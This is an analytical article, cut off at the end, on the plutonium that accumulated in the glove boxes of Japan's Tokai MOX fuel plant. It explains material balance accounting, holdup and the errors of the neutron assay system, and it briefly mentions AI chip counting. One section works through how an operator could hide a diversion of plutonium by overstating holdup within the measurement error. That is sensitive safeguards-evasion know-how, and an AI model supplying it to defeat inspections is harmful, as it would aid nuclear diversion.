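# The plutonium held up in Japan's Tokai fuel plant, and the parallel with uninstalled AI chips

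## The Tokai fuel plant and how its plutonium was accounted for

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, on Japan's Pacific coast, made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. Between 1988 and 1994, about 70 kilograms of plutonium collected inside its glove boxes, the sealed chambers where machines, or workers using built-in gloves, process the powder. The plant's operator and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world, knew about the plutonium and measured it in place, but not precisely enough to rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. The public learned of this only in May 1994. By November 1996, cleaning out the equipment had reduced the gap in the accounts to less than 10 kilograms. Counting AI chips may involve a related difficulty, since some existing chips are not running in any data centre.

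The plutonium had built up in Tokai's fuel plant, which is separate from the reprocessing plant, and it was not discovered in 1994. Press reports that year often got these basic facts wrong. *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, opened by reporting that the Tokai reprocessing plant "had found" 154 pounds of plutonium. The Independent ran its story under the headline *Japan's missing plutonium*.

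The Nuclear Monitor article reports that officials had known about the problem since 1988. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, engineers and IAEA inspectors noticed the build-up soon after the plant started operating in October 1988, and Japan and the agency then discussed it quietly for years. Officials under criticism had an obvious interest in saying so, but a technical paper from before the controversy supports them. In *Portable Gamma-Ray Holdup and Attributes Measurements of High- and Variable-Burnup Plutonium*, Wenz, Russo and colleagues (1991), a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and the plant's own operator, told a conference in Albuquerque how they had measured the plutonium stuck in most of the plant's glove boxes. The operator therefore already knew about the problem when it was disclosed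 in May 1994. The operator's engineers Uematsu, Kashiro and Tobita (2002) blurred this a little when they wrote, in *Dismantling of Gloveboxes for MOX Fuel Fabrication by a Glovebox Dismantling Facility*, that the accumulation "appeared as a significant issue" in 1994.

The fuel plant is easily confused with the reprocessing plant, because both stand on the same site and handle plutonium. The Tokai reprocessing plant, which began reprocessing in September 1977, dissolved spent reactor fuel and separated out the plutonium and uranium. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) records that its plutonium went to three Japanese reactors, Joyo, Monju and Fugen. The fuel plant comes later in the chain and turns clean oxide powder into fuel. *Data*, a note on the 2004 inventory by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC) in Tokyo, shows that Japan's plutonium statistics list the two plants separately.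 The reprocessing plant later had a shortfall of its own, which the newspaper Dawn reported, so confusing the plants also means confusing two different gaps.

### The plant and its production line

The Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC) operated the plant. Japan set up this state body in 1967 to develop reactors that use plutonium efficiently and the fuel cycle to support them. *International Safeguards* (Bartels 1989), an introduction to the subject by an American energy official, attributes the policy to energy security, since Japan has few energy resources. PNC later became the Japan Nuclear Cycle Development Institute and then part of JAEA, so later papers about the plant use those names.

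PNC began building the plant in 1982 and finished installing the equipment in 1987. After test runs, it started making fuel for Joyo, an experimental fast reactor, in November 1988, according to *An Introduction of Automated MOX Facility, PFPF* (Nakano, Ohtani and colleagues, 1989). Press reports put the start-up a month earlier, probably because the two dates mark different steps in starting production. In November 1989 PNC began making fuel for Monju, a larger prototype fast breeder, which is a reactor designed to produce more plutonium than it consumes. Ohtani, Takahashi and colleagues put the plant's capacity at 5 tonnes a year of mixed oxide (MOX), a blend of plutonium oxide and uranium oxide powders from which reactor fuel is made. Fuel for fast reactors is usually some 20 to 30 per cent plutonium, so a full year's output would contain roughly 1 to 1.5 tonnes of plutonium.

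The MOX powder arrives in canisters. Machines blend it to the composition the reactor needs and press it into small pellets, and a furnace then sinters the pellets, heating them until the grains bond into a hard ceramic. The finished pellets are sealed in thin metal tubes to make fuel pins, or rods. A bundle of pins makes up an assembly, the unit that operators load into a reactor. Substandard pellets can go back into the process as scrap, and a little plutonium leaves the plant in waste. Once the plutonium is sealed in pins, accounting for it is fairly easy because each pin is a numbered object. Loose powder is harder to track because it spreads and settles on nearby surfaces.

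The 17 glove boxes at issue belonged to this part of the line. According to Uematsu and colleagues, a standard box for pellet fabrication was 3 metres long, 3 metres high and 1 metre wide, though some were twice as long. It had a body of 6-millimetre stainless steel and weighed up to about 6 tonnes. Material entered and left each box through a tube, half a metre across, that connected it to another glove box. Fabrication machinery, conveyors and control units filled almost all the space inside, and a worker with both arms in the gloves could reach only some of it.

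PNC automated the line to protect its workers from radiation. In a conventional MOX plant, the staff's radiation dose rises in proportion to the plutonium they handle, according to the abstract of *Material Accountancy System at a New Automated Mixed-Oxide Facility*. At Tokai, a computer-controlled system moved the powder and pellets, and in normal operation nobody needed direct access to them. Instruments measured each transfer container on its way between a glove box and an intermediate store, and the same computers updated the plant's material accounts in real time.

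This arrangement tracks containers very well. Plutonium left behind in a glove box never passes a measuring point on the way out, so it appears in the running accounts only as the difference between what went in and what came out. That difference is assumed to be still inside, but the container data do not show whether it is powder waiting for the next machine or dust on the back of a conveyor.

### What the IAEA verifies

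IAEA inspectors check that the nuclear material a state has declared stays in peaceful use. Diversion means taking that material for weapons or for any other purpose outside the safeguards agreement. A few grams would not help a weapons programme, so the agency uses a threshold called the significant quantity. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. The figure allows for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacture, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction.

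Eight kilograms is less than 1 per cent of the plutonium that would pass through the Tokai plant in a year at full capacity. Large fuel plants are hard to inspect because an error small enough to ignore in an ordinary factory can amount to enough plutonium for a bomb.

According to a 2007 report by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, the overall objective of inspections at the plant was to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium within one month. The time needed to turn diverted material into metal bomb components helps to explain this limit. The IAEA estimates one to three weeks for MOX, with mixtures towards the upper end, and seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal, so a month is slightly longer than the conversion would take. The estimates are for a state that has already built and tested everything it needs, and they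 exclude the time for transport and for assembling the weapon.

A state could take a significant quantity of the material all at once, which the agency calls abrupt diversion, or a little at a time, which it calls protracted diversion. The agency uses monthly inspections mainly to catch abrupt diversion. To detect protracted diversion, it relies largely on a yearly physical inventory, in which the operator measures or counts everything present and inspectors verify the result.

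Inspectors can check an amount of plutonium in two broad ways. Destructive analysis starts with weighing the item and taking a representative sample, which a laboratory typically dissolves in acid and analyses chemically. Nondestructive assay leaves the item intact and measures, from outside, the neutrons and gamma rays that plutonium emits spontaneously. The neutron count indicates how much of certain isotopes is present, and the gamma rays show the isotopic mix. Inspectors can work out the total plutonium from the two together.

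In the regime that PNNL described, inspectors weighed incoming canisters, checked them by nondestructive assay, and sent samples from randomly selected canisters for destructive analysis. They assayed the finished assemblies from outside and checked the length of the fuel in them. Waste was measured separately. To measure powder they could not reach inside the line, inspectors moved large neutron detectors up to the front and back of a glove box. Seals and cameras covered the stores. Some of this equipment, such as the system for sending data to the IAEA's Tokyo office, dates from after the events of 1994, but the glove box detectors were in place by 1991.

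The plant had the additional systems because PNC and the agency had not expected ordinary bookkeeping to be enough. According to PNNL, traditional measures based mainly on accountancy would not meet the objective there. PNC and Los Alamos began working together on automated detectors in 1986, and the arrangement became a formal agreement between PNC and the US Department of Energy in 1988, according to *Achievement of safeguards development at the plutonium fuel production facility*. PNNL thought this was perhaps the first plutonium-processing plant in the world whose designers had built in safeguards from the start.

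### The material balance

The books come together in one equation, which the operator and the inspectors work out for each accounting period:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. The first three terms give the amount that should be in the plant at the end of the period, and the closing inventory is the amount found there in the stocktake.

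Suppose a hypothetical plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400 and ships 380 as fuel and waste. It should hold 120 kilograms at the end. If the stocktake finds 112, MUF is 100 + 400 − 380 − 112 = 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity.

That result can occur without any theft, because every term in the equation is measured with some error. In a plant that handles powder, MUF is almost never zero. It can be negative, which makes it seem that the plant has gained plutonium. Statisticians therefore compare MUF with the spread that measurement error alone would produce. They also look at the running total over several periods, since a small loss that keeps recurring is more suspicious than one that comes and goes. But the IAEA's list of known concealment methods includes "diversion into MUF," in which someone removes plutonium and lets the measurement uncertainty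 cover the gap.

An innocent explanation for the missing 8 kilograms in the example would be that some powder is still in the machines. Holdup, or residual holdup, is the material that stays stuck in the equipment after operators have emptied it. In-process inventory is all the material inside the production line at a given moment, including what operators can empty out before a stocktake. Suppose one of the invented plant's glove boxes contains 20 kilograms of plutonium on an ordinary working day. For the stocktake, the staff run the line empty and collect 18.5 kilograms in containers that they can weigh and sample. The in-process inventory was 20 kilograms and the holdup is 1.5 kilograms.

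The designers at Tokai had also allowed for 1.5 kilograms per box, or about 25 kilograms over 17 boxes. So even on the original plan, the plant would have held about three significant quantities of plutonium that nobody could weigh.

Holdup belongs in the closing inventory because it is still in the plant. Suppose detectors outside the invented plant's glove boxes measure 7 kilograms of it in all. Counting this holdup raises the closing inventory from 112 to 119 kilograms and lowers MUF from 8 to 1. But the balance now depends on a measurement that is usually much less exact than the others in the equation. Destructive analysis requires weighing an item and taking a sample that represents the whole, and neither is possible with an uneven crust of powder inside a closed machine. Until someone opens the box and scrapes the powder out, nondestructive assay is the only way to measure it directly.

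## How plutonium collected in the glove boxes and what that did to the accounts

By May 1994 the Tokai glove boxes held an average of about 4 kilograms of stuck plutonium each, while the designers had allowed for 1.5 kilograms. Three boxes held far more than the average. MOX powder settled in the equipment faster than staff could remove it, and because the amount kept growing, it upset the plant's material balance year after year.

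### Why the powder stays behind

MOX powder is extremely fine. At another plant on the Tokai site, which makes the powder from plutonium and uranium solution, the individual particles average less than a tenth of a micrometre across, hundreds of times thinner than a human hair. Nakamura, Nakamichi and colleagues (2017), in *Development and Implementation of GloveBox Cleanout Assistance Tool (BCAT)*, reported that even slow ventilation easily blows such particles about. Glove boxes need ventilation to keep the air pressure inside below that of the room, so that any leak draws air in instead of letting plutonium out.

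A fine particle that lands on a surface tends to stay there. Any two surfaces in contact attract each other weakly through the van der Waals force, an electrical attraction between their molecules. For a small round grain, this pull is roughly proportional to the diameter, while the weight is proportional to the diameter cubed. A grain with a hundredth of the diameter therefore has a hundredth of the pull but only a millionth of the weight, so it sticks 10,000 times more strongly relative to its weight. This is why fine powder stays on a vertical steel panel until someone wipes it off, while sand slides off.

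Some of the powder settles where workers cannot wipe it up. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005), a conference paper by a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, attributed holdup to powder sticking to process equipment and gathering in cracks, corners and pores. *In Situ Assay of Plutonium Residual Holdup* (1984), issued by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to the plants it licenses, gave a similar list. It added that plutonium collects wherever air circulates poorly, on the walls and floors of glove boxes, and in the air filters and the ducts connected to them. Furnaces and grinders can hold it too, and they are often too dense for the plutonium's gamma rays to escape, which makes the deposit hard to measure as well as hard to reach.

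It is less clear which machines at the fuel plant held the most plutonium. The Christian Science Monitor reported that three glove boxes contained more than half of it, but did not say what equipment was in them. The conversion plant offers some indirect evidence. Nakamura and colleagues looked for hidden powder there by counting neutrons at 57 positions around the process room and calculating which parts of the glove boxes the neutrons came from. In an early test, readings were relatively high in the boxes where material moved into dishes for the furnace, where an air stream carried powder through pipes, and where powder was ground. The reading was relatively low in the box that carried filled canisters. Powder seems to collect where machines pour, blow or crush it in the open, so the blending and pressing machines are the most likely places for it at the fuel plant, though the equipment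 there was different.

*Estimation Methods for Process Holdup of Special Nuclear Materials* (Pillay, Picard and Marshall, 1984) describes an attempt at Los Alamos, mostly with uranium, to calculate holdup from the amount of material processed instead of measuring it. Records from working plants were too poor to use, so the team ran controlled experiments, including one on uranium dust, and added radioactive tracers to measure the deposits more accurately. The resulting formulas could often estimate holdup when the data were good and operation was steady. But in many cases holdup did not depend simply on throughput, because details such as the layout of the pipes also mattered. Tokai was a new plant with a new kind of production line, so its designers had no such data when they chose their figure of 1.5 kilograms.

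### Why cleaning did not keep up

Every powder plant has some holdup. Rundquist, Bray and colleagues concluded in *Material Control for a Reprocessing Plant* (1976), a study for the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, that careful design, such as avoiding sharp bends and crevices, can reduce holdup, but that only dismantling the equipment completely removes all of it. They distinguished between the material left when staff run the line empty without cleaning it and the smaller, roughly constant residue left after a proper cleaning. In their example, the first was three times the second. The amount a plant carries from one stocktake to the next therefore depends heavily on how well people can clean the equipment.

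Automation made cleaning harder at Tokai because the machines left little room for a gloved hand with a brush or scraper. The operator's staff recognised this early. In *A Measurement Method of Holdup in Glove Boxes of the PFPF*, Takahashi, Seya and Hirata (1990) wrote that a complete clean-out was difficult in practice because the equipment was not easy to overhaul. They also wanted to keep cleaning for inspections from disrupting production, and they proposed measuring the stuck material from outside the glove boxes with a hand-held neutron detector.

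Cleaning also exposes workers to the radiation that automation was meant to protect them from, because they must recover the powder with their hands close to it. Nakamura and colleagues described the same conflict at the conversion plant, where staff have a limited number of days to clean before each stocktake. Searching for loose powder outside the machines takes the most time and effort, and it increases workers' radiation dose, the risk of contamination and the wear on the rubber gloves.

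When the operator later retired some of the fuel plant's glove boxes, each held at most about 1 kilogram of leftover powder, yet Uematsu and colleagues found it very hard to scrape out through gloves. The replacement boxes had a system for recovering powder and preventing it from scattering, which suggests that the operator blamed the deposits on powder escaping from the machines as well as on the difficulty of cleaning it up.

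The Christian Science Monitor reported that staff cleaned the boxes twice a year, and that an official admitted this was not enough to remove the accumulated plutonium. The cleaning removed some of it, so the reported totals understate how much had escaped from the process over the years.

### How much there was

The newspaper gave rounded figures in pounds. An inspection in 1990 found about 44 pounds (20 kilograms) in the plant. In May 1994, three glove boxes held just under 95 pounds (43 kilograms) and the other fourteen held another 65 pounds (29 kilograms). These add up to just under 160 pounds (nearly 73 kilograms), but the same article opens with a total of about 150 pounds (68 kilograms). Lyman put the total at about 69 kilograms, and the calculations below use his figure.

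The 1990 amount was still within the designers' allowance, at 20 kilograms over 17 boxes, or about 1.2 kilograms each. But the plant had reached this level within about two years and the amount was still rising, which should have worried the engineers.

By 1994 the fourteen less affected boxes held about 2 kilograms each, somewhat more than the designers had expected. The other three averaged about 14 kilograms, nearly ten times the design figure, and each held well over a significant quantity. These three accounted for roughly four-fifths of the plutonium above the design allowance. Nuclear Monitor quoted Hironori Nakano, a spokesman for the operator, as saying, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line."

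The held-up plutonium grew from zero to 69 kilograms in about five and a half years, an average of 12.5 kilograms a year, or about one and a half significant quantities. The build-up was not slowing down. Between the 1990 inspection and May 1994, plutonium accumulated at 11 to 15 kilograms a year, depending on when in 1990 the inspection took place. If the plant ran at full capacity, roughly 1 per cent of the plutonium it processed stayed behind, and the share was higher if it ran below capacity.

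At Tokai, 1 per cent of the plutonium was left in the machinery, a loss an ordinary factory might accept. So after each half-yearly cleaning, the glove boxes held on average about 6 kilograms more plutonium than after the previous one.

### Only the change in holdup enters the balance

Holdup affects a plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) when it changes between the opening and closing inventories. According to NRC guidance, holdup can be large compared with the MUF and still have no significant effect on it, provided the holdup stays reasonably constant.

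To see why, divide the plutonium in the plant into the part that staff can weigh in containers and the part stuck in the equipment. With perfect measurements and no theft, whatever enters the plant either leaves it or stays inside:

weighable stock at start + holdup at start + receipts − shipments = weighable stock at end + holdup at end

Moving the holdup to one side gives:

weighable stock at start + receipts − shipments − weighable stock at end = holdup at end − holdup at start

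The left-hand side is the MUF accountants would calculate if they ignored holdup completely, and the right-hand side is the growth in holdup during the year.

A hypothetical plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium that can be weighed and 25 kilograms stuck in its glove boxes. During the year it receives 1,000 kilograms and ships 1,000. If the holdup is still 25 kilograms at the end, the weighable stock is still 300, and MUF is 300 + 1,000 − 1,000 − 300 = 0. The stuck plutonium doesn't affect the result, and neither would a constant holdup of 250 kilograms.

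Even if the plant had performed exactly as Tokai's designers expected, 25 kilograms of plutonium would have built up in the empty boxes, and accounts that ignored holdup would have shown a MUF of the same amount. The deposit would then have stopped growing, and the annual MUF would have returned to zero. At Tokai the deposit kept growing, so a similar discrepancy appeared every year and the running total kept rising.

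### One year's balance, worked twice

If the invented plant's holdup grows at Tokai's average rate, it rises from 56.5 to 69 kilograms in one year. The 12.5 kilograms that stick in the equipment reduce the weighable stock from 300 to 287.5 kilograms. The accountants can leave holdup out of the inventory, or measure it and record the result.

| Kilograms of plutonium | Holdup left out | Holdup booked |
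|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 300 | 300 + 56.5 = 356.5 |
| Receipts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shipments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Closing inventory | 287.5 | 287.5 + 69 = 356.5 |
| MUF | 12.5 | 0 |

Recording the holdup as inventory closes the gap in the accounts, but the resulting zero is only as reliable as the holdup measurement. Lyman put the overall uncertainty of the Glove Box Assay System (GBAS), the neutron detectors built to measure the Tokai boxes from outside, at about 15 per cent. If that is the standard error, meaning the typical size of a measurement's error, it comes to about 10 kilograms on a holdup of 69 kilograms.

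The effect of detector error on a single year's MUF depends on whether the errors at the two stocktakes are related. If the detectors read 15 per cent too high both times, most of the error cancels, leaving 15 per cent of the 12.5 kilograms of growth, or about 2 kilograms. If the errors are unrelated, they combine to about 13 kilograms, as large as the gap that booking the holdup was supposed to explain.

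The glove boxes were empty when the plant opened, so over the plant's whole history there is no opening error to cancel the closing one. Leaving holdup out gives a cumulative MUF of 69 kilograms, while booking it gives zero with a standard error of about 10 kilograms. That error is larger than a significant quantity. Lyman counted the 69 kilograms as MUF, but Japanese officials insisted that the plutonium was measured and present.

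Under NRC guidance, if the error in the measured holdup is small enough to keep the whole plant's error within its permitted limit, the operator may record the measured amount in its accounts and need not clean further for accounting purposes. If the error is too large, the operator should use the measurements to find the biggest deposits, recover them, and measure what is left.

The amount of holdup can matter as much as the quality of the detector. Rundquist and colleagues calculated the errors for a model plant that made 200 tonnes of MOX fuel a year and took stock every two months, assuming a 30 per cent calibration error in the holdup measurement. With 6 kilograms left after cleaning, holdup contributed about a tenth of the variance, a measure of the combined error in the plant's accounts. With 18 kilograms, it contributed about half, and the limit of error on MUF rose from 4.1 to 5.5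 kilograms.

Errors of 40 to 60 per cent were considered normal for plants in the 1970s. GBAS was a good instrument by that standard, but it had to measure far more plutonium than the 6 kilograms in the model plant.

Recovering the powder reduces the error much faster than improving the detector. Nakamura and colleagues report that, at the conversion plant, the uncertainty for powder collected in a container is about a tenth of that for powder still in the glove box. If the same ratio held for Tokai's 69 kilograms, recovering 59 kilograms and leaving 10 in the boxes would cut the standard error from about 10 kilograms to less than 2.

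### Hiding a removal in overstated holdup

The same arithmetic shows how an operator could conceal a theft. Suppose that in the year worked above someone removes 8 kilograms of plutonium from the line, and that only 4.5 kilograms stick in the equipment. The weighable stock still falls to 287.5 kilograms, but the true holdup at the end of the year is 61 kilograms, not 69. An honest balance would show the loss:

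356.5 + 1,000 − 1,000 − (287.5 + 61) = 8 kilograms

If the operator reports a holdup of 69 kilograms, the closing inventory is 356.5 kilograms and material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero, because the books list the stolen plutonium as powder in the machines.

Inspectors can check the claim by measuring the boxes, but with a standard error of 15 per cent they could easily read 69 kilograms when the true figure was 61. If the plant had kept to its design allowance of 25 kilograms, the standard error would be just under 4 kilograms, and an overstatement of 8 kilograms would probably stand out because it would be more than twice that.

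An overstatement is also easier to maintain once it is in the books. The following year opens with a declared holdup of 69 kilograms and a true holdup of 61. If another 12.5 kilograms accumulate, the operator declares 81.5 when the true figure is 73.5. The false 8 kilograms appear in both the opening and closing inventories, so they cancel and MUF is zero again. Inspectors who looked only at the annual balances would see nothing wrong in any later year.

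This can happen even if the operator is honest. If its detectors read 8 kilograms too high at a stocktake, MUF is minus 8 kilograms. An employee could then steal 8 kilograms and bring the balance back to zero. Errors in the other direction produce false alarms. When Nakamura and colleagues first did their neutron survey of the conversion plant, they found plutonium that nobody had measured. Powder that the staff miss in this way adds to MUF even though it has never left the building.

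The Christian Science Monitor reported that even prominent critics of Japan's nuclear programme doubted that any plutonium had left the fuel plant. But the annual accounts could not confirm that none had left, because the books could balance even if the holdup figure was false. To test the figure properly, someone has to open the glove boxes, recover the powder and compare its weight with the amount in the books.

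## How the trapped plutonium was measured and what the measurement could not rule out

PNC introduced the Glove Box Assay System (GBAS) at the plant in May 1990. It relied on neutrons, which pass easily through the steel of a glove box. Published figures for its error range from about 5 to 15 per cent. With 69 kilograms of holdup, even a 5 per cent error would keep the system from reliably detecting a loss of 8 kilograms.

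### The plant's neutron counters

GBAS was one of several neutron counters that Los Alamos and PNC developed for the plant. *Safeguards Instrumentation for Continuous Unattended Monitoring in Plutonium Fuel Fabrication Plants* (Menlove, Miller and colleagues, 1993) described a set that covered every stage from the arriving powder to the finished fuel and the waste.

| Counter | What it measures |
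|---|---|
| Canister counter | MOX powder as it arrives |
| Material Accountancy Glove Box counter (MAGB) | Transfer containers inside the production line |
| Fuel-pin counter | Trays of up to 24 finished pins |
| Capsule counter | Complete fuel assemblies |
| Inventory sample counter | Small samples on their way to chemical analysis |
| Waste-drum counter | 200-litre drums of waste |
| GBAS | Powder stuck in glove boxes, furnaces and other equipment |

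Most of these counters measure objects of known size and shape in a fixed position. An automated plant suits them well because it uses standard containers and its machines put them in the same place every time. Menlove and colleagues reported an accuracy of better than 1 per cent for a finished assembly.

MAGB is the system most similar to GBAS. Menlove, Augustson and Abedin-Zadeh described it as two slab-shaped detectors mounted on the sides of a glove box, so the hardware is similar. According to *Advanced material accountancy glove box assay system for process material at PFPF* (2002), the plant installed MAGB in August 1989, and in August 2000 the operator and Los Alamos added a version that also measures gamma rays. Unlike MAGB, which measures powder in a container, GBAS has to measure whatever has settled anywhere in a box full of machinery.

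The errors in GBAS came from the steps that converted neutron readings into kilograms, not from the electronics. Menlove and colleagues checked the counters repeatedly against small sources of californium, a strong neutron emitter, and the readings varied by 0.1 per cent over two years without any adjustment.

### Counting neutrons that arrive together

A GBAS detector is a pair of polyethylene slabs, one for each side of the glove box, with tubes of helium-3 gas inside them. The neighbouring conversion plant used the same system, with slabs 1.7 metres high, 1 metre wide and 8 centimetres thick that each weighed about 200 kilograms (Nakamura, Hosoma and Tanaka, 2002, *Development of Safeguard Technology for Plutonium Inventory Verification in a Glove Box*). The polyethylene slows the neutrons, which lose energy each time they hit one of its hydrogen atoms. A helium-3 nucleus readily absorbs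 a slow neutron and then breaks into two charged fragments, which produce an electrical pulse.

A standard glove box, 3 metres square, was too large for one pair of slabs to cover. *Holdup Counters for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (Abedin-Zadeh, Miller and colleagues, 1990) describes a portable lifter that moved the slabs around to map the entire box. Without overlap, this takes at least six positions for a standard box and twelve for one twice as long. The sum of the readings is proportional to the amount of neutron-emitting plutonium inside.

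A total neutron count would be a poor measure of the amount of plutonium, because plutonium oxide produces neutrons in two ways. Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously, usually releasing two or three neutrons at once. Plutonium also emits alpha particles, which knock single neutrons out of light atoms such as the oxygen in the oxide. The number of these single neutrons depends on the powder's chemistry and moisture, so it can change while the amount of plutonium stays the same.

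GBAS avoids this problem by counting neutrons that arrive together. Each time a tube records a neutron, the electronics count any others that arrive within some tens of microseconds, roughly the time a neutron takes to slow down in the polyethylene and reach a tube. Unrelated neutrons sometimes arrive in the same interval by chance, so the electronics count again about a millisecond later, after any neutrons from the original fission have disappeared, and subtract the second count from the first. The remainder is a measure of the spontaneous fissions.

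According to Nakamura and colleagues, GBAS records about 5 per cent of the neutrons, so the chance of recording both neutrons of a given pair is 0.05 × 0.05, or about 1 in 400. That is still enough, because one gram of plutonium-240 undergoes more than 400 spontaneous fissions a second.

### From neutrons to total plutonium

The plutonium that matters most for a bomb, plutonium-239, hardly contributes to this count. The signal comes from the isotopes with even numbers, mainly plutonium-240, with smaller contributions from plutonium-238 and plutonium-242. Analysts combine them into one quantity, the effective plutonium-240 mass, which is the mass of pure plutonium-240 that would give the same signal:

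effective Pu-240 = 2.52 × Pu-238 + Pu-240 + 1.68 × Pu-242

The multipliers reflect how strong a signal each isotope gives per gram compared with plutonium-240. The total plutonium mass is the effective mass divided by the effective fraction, which is the same sum calculated for one kilogram of that plutonium.

The estimated total therefore depends heavily on the isotopic mix. Wenz and colleagues had several reference samples with different mixes, and for their measurements they used the one whose radiation most resembled that of the plant's material. It contained 0.9 per cent plutonium-238, 24.1 per cent plutonium-240 and 3.6 per cent plutonium-242, which gives an effective fraction of 0.324. If GBAS measures 1.3 kilograms of effective plutonium-240 in a box, the total is 1.3 ÷ 0.324, or about 4 kilograms. Another sample, from fuel that had spent less time in a reactor, had an effective fraction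 of 0.228. With that mix, the same neutron signal would mean 5.7 kilograms.

A laboratory can measure the mix in a container of fresh powder from a sample. A crust that has built up over five years blends many batches, and Wenz and colleagues described such deposits as unknown mixtures of plutonium of different ages and histories. For their gamma-ray results, they used the average composition the operator had declared. Inspectors could test that average against samples from elsewhere on the line, but they could not easily sample the crust itself. An error in the average would probably have been much smaller than in the example above, but it would have affected the results for many boxes in the same direction.

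### Calibrating the detectors in place

Calculating the effective mass also requires knowing how strong a signal each gram produces in a particular glove box. The most direct way to find out is to put a known amount of plutonium inside and measure how much the reading changes. The NRC recommended doing this before a plant installs new equipment, because it considered the procedure impractical, if not impossible, in equipment already in use.

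According to Wenz and colleagues, the team at Tokai placed mixed-oxide (MOX) reference material in each glove box, scanned the box for neutrons, then removed the material and scanned again. The neutrons in the second scan came from the holdup, the plutonium trapped in the box. That scan therefore measured the holdup, and it could also be subtracted from the first scan to isolate the signal from the reference material.

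Suppose, with invented numbers, that the empty line gives a reading of 400, and that the reading rises to 500 when staff put 1 kilogram of reference plutonium inside. One kilogram adds 100, so the original 400 corresponds to 4 kilograms of holdup. Abedin-Zadeh and colleagues also used MCNP, a Los Alamos computer program that simulates the paths of individual neutrons, to design the detectors and help with the calibration.

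The measurement assumes that the crust behaves like the reference material, and this assumption is weak. Neutrons from powder at the back of a hopper may be less likely to reach a tube than neutrons from a container near the middle of the box. GBAS counts pairs, so both neutrons must be detected. If each neutron from the crust is 10 per cent less likely to register than one from the reference, the signal per kilogram falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of the reference value. The 4 kilograms calculated in the example would then actually be 4.9 kilograms.

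Scanning the whole box reduces this error, because a deposit that is far from the slab in one position is near it in another. Menlove and colleagues found that scanning also averaged out differences between boxes containing hoppers, blenders, grinders and filters. But averaging works best when the powder is spread out, and a large deposit in one corner could still bias the result.

Neutrons from neighboring glove boxes are another source of error. The boxes stood in a connected line, and Nakamura and colleagues report that background neutrons affect GBAS. A lightly loaded box next to one of the three heavily loaded ones would have been especially hard to measure.

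Large deposits also amplify their own neutron signal. A neutron from one plutonium nucleus can split another, which releases more neutrons at almost the same moment, and GBAS counts them as if they came from additional plutonium. For 100 grams of plutonium oxide in a small can, the NRC put the effect at 1 to 2 per cent of the neutron output. The effect grows with the amount of plutonium and depends on how thickly the powder lies. Analysts can correct for it, but they have to assume the shape of a deposit that nobody has seen.

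PNC and Los Alamos later designed an improved system, Super GBAS, to reduce the errors from uneven deposits and neighbouring boxes. They aimed for an accuracy better than 10 per cent, which suggests they did not believe the original GBAS had achieved it.

### Checking neutrons against gamma rays

The neutron results had one independent check. Wenz and colleagues measured most of the boxes with a portable gamma-ray detector, held in front of each glove port for 50 to 100 seconds. Unlike neutrons, gamma rays lose much of their strength in steel, so the team looked at the machinery inside each box and estimated an average thickness of 3, 6 or 10 millimetres of steel. They doubled the reading where the estimate was 10 millimetres.

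On average, the gamma-ray results were 17 per cent higher than the neutron results. The ratio between the two varied from box to box with a standard deviation of 28 per cent, which the team attributed mainly to its guesses about the steel. After the team reanalysed the data to remove interference from americium, which forms as plutonium ages, the gamma-ray results averaged 9 per cent below the neutron results, and the scatter rose to 35 per cent.

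Wenz and colleagues considered the agreement reasonable. It makes a gross error in GBAS unlikely, because the gamma rays would probably have revealed an error of a factor of two. They could not have revealed a bias of 10 or 15 per cent, since a change in the analysis alone moved the average by 26 percentage points.

Gamma-ray measurements of holdup are still about this uncertain. *Implementation of a System of Gamma Imagers for Measuring* puts the uncertainty of the traditional method at around 28 per cent for glove boxes in a current American plutonium programme, where shielding also interferes with the measurements. According to *Development of a Continuous, Unattended Quality Control Method*, two US national laboratories have since developed a detector that hangs from the glove-box light fittings and measures continuously.

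The NRC recommended keeping a record of how measured holdup compared with the amounts later recovered, and using it to improve the calibration. The machinery at Tokai made full recovery difficult, so in 1994 the people relying on GBAS had no complete comparison of this kind.

### What the error figures cover

The lowest figure, 5 per cent, comes from Menlove and colleagues. They calibrated each glove box separately and reported an "average variation" of about 5 per cent between the calibrations, so a gram of reference plutonium gave nearly the same signal in every box. The figure doesn't include errors from the crust lying somewhere other than where the reference material was placed, or from using the wrong isotopic mix. If "average variation" means the average distance from the mean, the standard deviation would be slightly larger, at about 6 per cent.

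Wenz and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of a neutron measurement of a glove box at about 10 per cent. They presumably meant one standard deviation, because they compared it with a standard deviation of 28 per cent for the gamma-to-neutron ratio. Their estimate does not apply to the total for the plant.

Lyman attributed part of his 15 per cent to measurement biases. His figure is the most relevant of the three for judging the accounts because it is an overall one. But he wrote as a critic of the industry more than ten years after the event, and he did not say whether 15 per cent was one standard deviation or a wider range.

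The three figures are compatible, because the same instrument could have calibrations that agree to 5 per cent, an error of 10 per cent on a typical box and an overall error of 15 per cent once shared biases are included. The 5 per cent should not be taken as the error on the 69 kilograms.

### How much could go missing unnoticed

The apparent shortfall is the amount of holdup in the books minus the amount inspectors measure. Even if nothing is missing, measurement errors will produce shortfalls scattered around zero. We assume that these shortfalls follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

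Inspectors set the alarm threshold at 1.645σ, which keeps false alarms to 5 per cent because a bell curve has 5 per cent of its area beyond that point.

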